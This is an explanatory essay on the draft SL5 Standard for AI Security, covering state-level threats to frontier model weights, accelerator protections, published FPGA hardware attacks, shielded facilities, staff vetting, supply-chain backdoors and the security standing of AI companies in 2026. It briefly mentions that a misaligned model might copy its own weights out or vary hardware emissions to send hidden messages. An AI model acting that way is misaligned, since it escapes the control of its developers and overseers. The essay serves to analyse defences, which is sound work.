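The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. It describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. They can also use infrastructure and secret access that their government has built up over decades. The standard was still a draft, version 0.1, after its June 4 update (SL5 Task Force, 2026).

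This attacker has far more resources than the people who broke the FPGAs' security. The cheaper laser set-up that Krachenfels and colleagues described costs around $100,000, so $1 billion would buy 10,000 of them. A thousand people working for three years would provide 3,000 person-years of work, while Tajik and colleagues needed less than ten working days to read a decrypted bitstream with a laser. A state would probably spend most of its effort on getting physical access to the hardware, which those researchers already had.

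A state might spend this much on a developer that is close to automating AI research. This is the draft's primary use case, because a model that can improve its successors would be worth a great deal to a rival government. The draft also treats AI models as possible insiders, since a misaligned model might try to copy itself out. It has no measures specifically for that threat yet, but according to the draft, the defences against states should cover much of it.

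### What the draft asks of an accelerator

The accelerator has to protect the weights even if the attacker controls the rest of the server, taps the cables or attacks the chip itself. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator cuts off the server's access to the memory it is about to use, then decrypts the data and starts computing. It encrypts the results before restoring the server's access.

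The accelerator must also refuse any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, even if the server's administrator tries to install it. The draft treats this as essential because the firmware runs the other protections. Someone who could replace the firmware could turn off memory isolation, attestation and encryption.

| Requirement | What the draft asks for | Where current products stand |
|---|---|---|
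| Root of trust | An identity key set at the factory, key storage that the server cannot read, and attestation | NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a factory identity key and attestation |
| Memory isolation | The accelerator alone decides what the server can read | On NVIDIA's Blackwell, isolation depends on the main processor's TEE |
| Encrypted links | Encryption of all data between accelerators | Blackwell encrypts these links, but Hopper leaves them unencrypted when one virtual machine uses eight GPUs |
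| Tamper protection | Protection wherever data is unencrypted, including compute cores and memory | Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, or at least sophisticated ones |
| Execution integrity | Only signed code runs, and approved operations cannot combine to leak data | Blackwell's code checks also depend on the main processor, and no commercial accelerator prevents harmful combinations |

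Tamper protection is the hardest of these gaps to close. The draft sensibly extends it to the whole area where data is unencrypted, because the weights are readable there. But the draft leaves the choice of mechanism to each developer, and the available mechanisms are weak against a state. Researchers have frozen FPGAs before the chips could erase their keys, and Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures.

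Chip makers also have to build these features into the design before it goes to the factory, so developers have to ask for them years before they need the chips.

### Why the draft adds guards, shielding and vetting

Most published attacks on FPGAs require the attacker to spend time alone with the chip. Even the laser attack that extracts a key in under 15 minutes needed hours of preparation with the chip under a microscope. A chip that can resist attack for an hour is therefore useful if guards arrive in ten minutes, but it adds little protection if a thief can take it home.

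The SL5 draft therefore puts the accelerators in rooms built to the US intelligence community's rules for its own secret facilities. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and visitors enter through paired doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind someone else. Alarms cover the entrances and the interior. Guards must respond within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the protected material is stored.

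That response time would defeat most of the published laboratory attacks if a break-in set off the alarm. It would not reliably stop someone from fitting DDRop's small circuit board, which takes minutes to install. An authorised employee would not set off an intrusion alarm, so the draft also requires two authorised people in the room.

Shielding deals with attackers outside the room. The draft calls for metal racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Decibels are logarithmic, so the power that gets out falls by a factor of

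10^(100/10) = 10¹⁰

or ten billion. The strength of the signal, which is proportional to the square root of its power, falls by a factor of 100,000.

If the signal is 100,000 times weaker and the background noise stays the same, a weak correlation between the attacker's predictions and the signal falls by about the same factor. A rule of thumb for power analysis is that the number of measurements needed grows with the square of that factor, which here is ten billion. An attack that needed 16,000 measurements, as on the Spartan-6, would then need 160 trillion. This is only an illustration, because the Spartan-6 researchers held their probe close to the chip. It also assumes that the rack stays shut, because the shielding doesn't protect against a probe inside it.

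Another reason the draft gives for shielded racks is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. The draft leaves open how much shielding is necessary and lists a weaker specification as a possibility.

Vetting is meant to keep a state from placing or recruiting an insider. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances. At the top two levels, employees and their references are also interviewed. Developers repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff with more access must also report foreign contacts and travel.

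But a company can't search intelligence files, and a foreign service can prepare a recruit to pass ordinary checks. The draft acknowledges that private vetting is inherently limited and developers may need the government's help. It also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, but asks whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. A security chief under pressure to open a new data centre is poorly placed to refuse certification.

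### How far the FPGA record predicts a state's success

The published attacks set a minimum for what a state can do. If a small university group can read a key with a rented laser microscope, so can an intelligence agency, which can hire people with the same training. The agency may also know methods that nobody has published. RAND included a few advanced attack methods in its list because several experts testified that states had used them, although there was no public evidence of this.

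It is harder to infer how well an accelerator in a guarded building would resist attack. The researchers had physical access to their chips, and often had public manuals, development boards or recordings made with known keys. A state could buy commercial GPUs to practise on, so a developer shouldn't assume the attacker is unfamiliar with them. But the state would still have to repeat the attack on the one machine that holds the weights.

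Many of the broken chips were also old designs that lacked the newer defences that kept Hettwer and colleagues from recovering a full key in 2021. But newer chips have had other problems, including the signature bypass described in JustSTART, so being newer is only modest evidence that a chip is secure.

Published research is also skewed towards successful attacks. A team that spends a year failing to break a chip may have little to publish, so we can't estimate from published work how often attacks fail. The 2021 result is useful partly because the researchers reported where they got stuck.

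The absence of a published break could mean that a device is strong or that few people have tried. Suppose there is an even chance that a chip has a flaw that university teams could find. Suppose also that each team that studies it has a 20 percent chance of finding and publishing the flaw, independently of the others. If n teams have studied the chip and published nothing, the probability that it has such a flaw is

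0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 1)

With one team, this is 44 percent, only slightly below the 50 percent we started with. With ten teams, it is about 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show why a lack of reported attacks is much stronger evidence of security for a heavily studied chip than for one that few outsiders can obtain.

The makers of protected GPUs and high-security enclosures keep much of the design secret, so these products are probably closer to the one-team case. Even ten failed attempts by universities would be weak evidence that an attacker with better tools would fail.

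If a state has an accelerator in its own laboratory and a valuable key is still inside, the developer should plan as though the state has the key. The FPGA attacks don't prove that the state would succeed in extracting it, but no public evidence justifies relying on the state to fail when a frontier model is at stake.

### Compromise before delivery

A state could alter the hardware before it reaches the data centre instead of breaking in. It could add a hidden function to the chip's design, replace a component on the circuit board, or install its own firmware. The SL5 draft warns that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Guarding the room offers little help, because the machine would already be compromised when it arrived.

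The US Defense Department's guidance for FPGAs covers threats such as counterfeit chips, tampered design software, hidden functions in circuits bought from other companies, and changes to the FPGA's own design. The department's Joint Federated Assurance Center, based at the National Security Agency (NSA), defines three levels of assurance. The level an FPGA needs depends on how badly the country would suffer if someone subverted the system containing it, and on how much that system relies on the chip. An FPGA used as the root of trust for frontier weights would presumably need a high level.

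The buyer of an FPGA loads the circuit after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory may not know what the chip will eventually do. That helps protect the buyer's circuit, but the decryption engine and signature check are already fixed when the chip leaves the factory, and a saboteur knows what they are for. Most of an AI accelerator is also fixed at the factory, and its purpose is just as clear to a saboteur.

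Under the draft, developers would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They would check that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. For critical components, the draft also recommends X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests.

Sampling is weak against a selective attacker. If a fraction f of the chips has been altered, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

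1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose an attacker has altered 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000. A random sample of 100 has slightly less than a 10 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the attacker has altered all 10,000, every chip in the sample will be altered, but the tester still has to recognise the alteration. A well-made backdoor would leave the memory isolation and attestation working until it received a secret signal, so the chip would pass the tests in the draft.

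Signed firmware doesn't fully solve the problem either, because someone who steals or misuses the manufacturer's signing key can supply firmware that the accelerator will accept. Customers also can't confirm that nobody kept a copy of the identity keys during manufacturing.

The draft recommends buying from several suppliers where possible and screening people who develop critical components. It requires traffic between buildings to pass through two encryption devices from different makers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. This is much harder to do with accelerators. Few companies make chips suitable for frontier models, and each chip has to decrypt the weights it uses, so adding accelerators from a second maker would give an attacker a second design to search for flaws.

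Attackers can also use compromised hardware to alter AI models, which could let them sabotage the work the models do. The draft aims to prevent this as well as theft. An October 2026 demonstration involving NVIDIA and Eclypsium, a security company, concerned altering models. It did not concern extracting weights, so it is not evidence that the same route would yield a copy of them.

### The case that SL5 is reachable

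The draft's writers believe developers could have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they start on the slow parts now, but they don't predict that this will happen without a deliberate effort. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page about the group behind the draft, SL5 will probably arrive after automated AI research "on the default path".

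According to an essay published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, no existing facility or security plan allows full use of a frontier model while defending it against a top-priority state operation. The essay, whose author helped write RAND's 2024 report, proposes a government-led sprint of two to three years, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

The first buildings would be small pilots that run finished models but don't train new ones from scratch. In an emergency, they could also protect a model whose importance became clear only after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and companies would help run them.

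Parts of this are plausible on the proposed schedule. Governments already build guarded, shielded rooms and vet the people who enter them, so these measures need money and legal authority more than new science. IFP points out that the US government has declined to share some of its anti-tamper technology. If the government released it to chip makers, they might be able to skip some of the research.

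The accelerators are the part of the timetable most likely to slip. Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that if manufacturers had started work on built-in FlexHEG protection when the draft appeared in March 2026, the new chips would displace older ones in frontier AI development between late 2029 and early 2034. A single secure facility would need far fewer chips and could get them sooner, but the draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A facility that opened in 2029 would probably rely more on its walls and staff for security than on protection built into its chips.

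### The case against, and what an isolated system gives up

Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND assumed that frontier models normally have to be available online for commercial use, which it said severely limits how far a developer can isolate them. It expected adequate security to require much more investment than developers were on course to make.

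The SL5 draft proposes removing the internet connection, arguing that a frontier model's value will come increasingly from research inside the company. Customers would then have to use other models, or the developer would have to accept weaker protection for the models it sells.

So the two sides are partly talking about different systems. An isolated research model in a government-style facility might resist a state for some time. The evidence that a chatbot with millions of users could be protected to the same standard is much weaker, and even the draft contains no attempt to do so.

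Isolation also makes training harder. Developers may want to train one model across several sites, but the draft doesn't allow direct network links between the enclaves that hold weights. It speculates that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. It leaves open whether long-distance connections can ever be safe from a state, even with two encryption devices at each end. If they can't, developers may have to train their most sensitive models in one building.

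These costs give each company a reason to wait for the others. A forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, accepts that real assurance would require SL5 but argues that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because the company would be under time pressure from less careful rivals. IFP also points to competition, and adds that a company bears only part of the harm if someone compromises its model.

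### Where the companies stood in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below RAND's third security level (SL-3), which is not meant to stop states, according to security assessments that the Financial Times reported on December 4. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). She said better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, which could slow development.

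Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). This is a fair objection to the exact rating, because an outsider can't see every control. It matters less to whether the safeguards would stop a state, because Anthropic's own risk report in August described sophisticated insiders and states using previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for them. The company said that no frontier developer meets that standard and that it was investing heavily to reach it.

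*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, also places frontier companies at roughly the third level. It describes a reported breach in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. They reportedly gained use of the model rather than its weights, and they didn't need to attack a chip. A state would look for similar openings before trying a laser attack on the hardware.

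The jump from the third level to the fifth in two or three years would be very large, and several former officials doubt that companies will make it voluntarily. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs should "be required to do a lot more". In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

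In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues compared four ways to govern the security of frontier AI, drawing on security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They judged that standards set in law and enforced by a regulator offered the best chance of defending against states. The regulator could inspect companies, order government hackers to test their defences, and suspend operations that failed. This option would also cost industry the most. A voluntary scheme run by the companies would be cheaper, but its standards would probably be more lenient to get companies to join.
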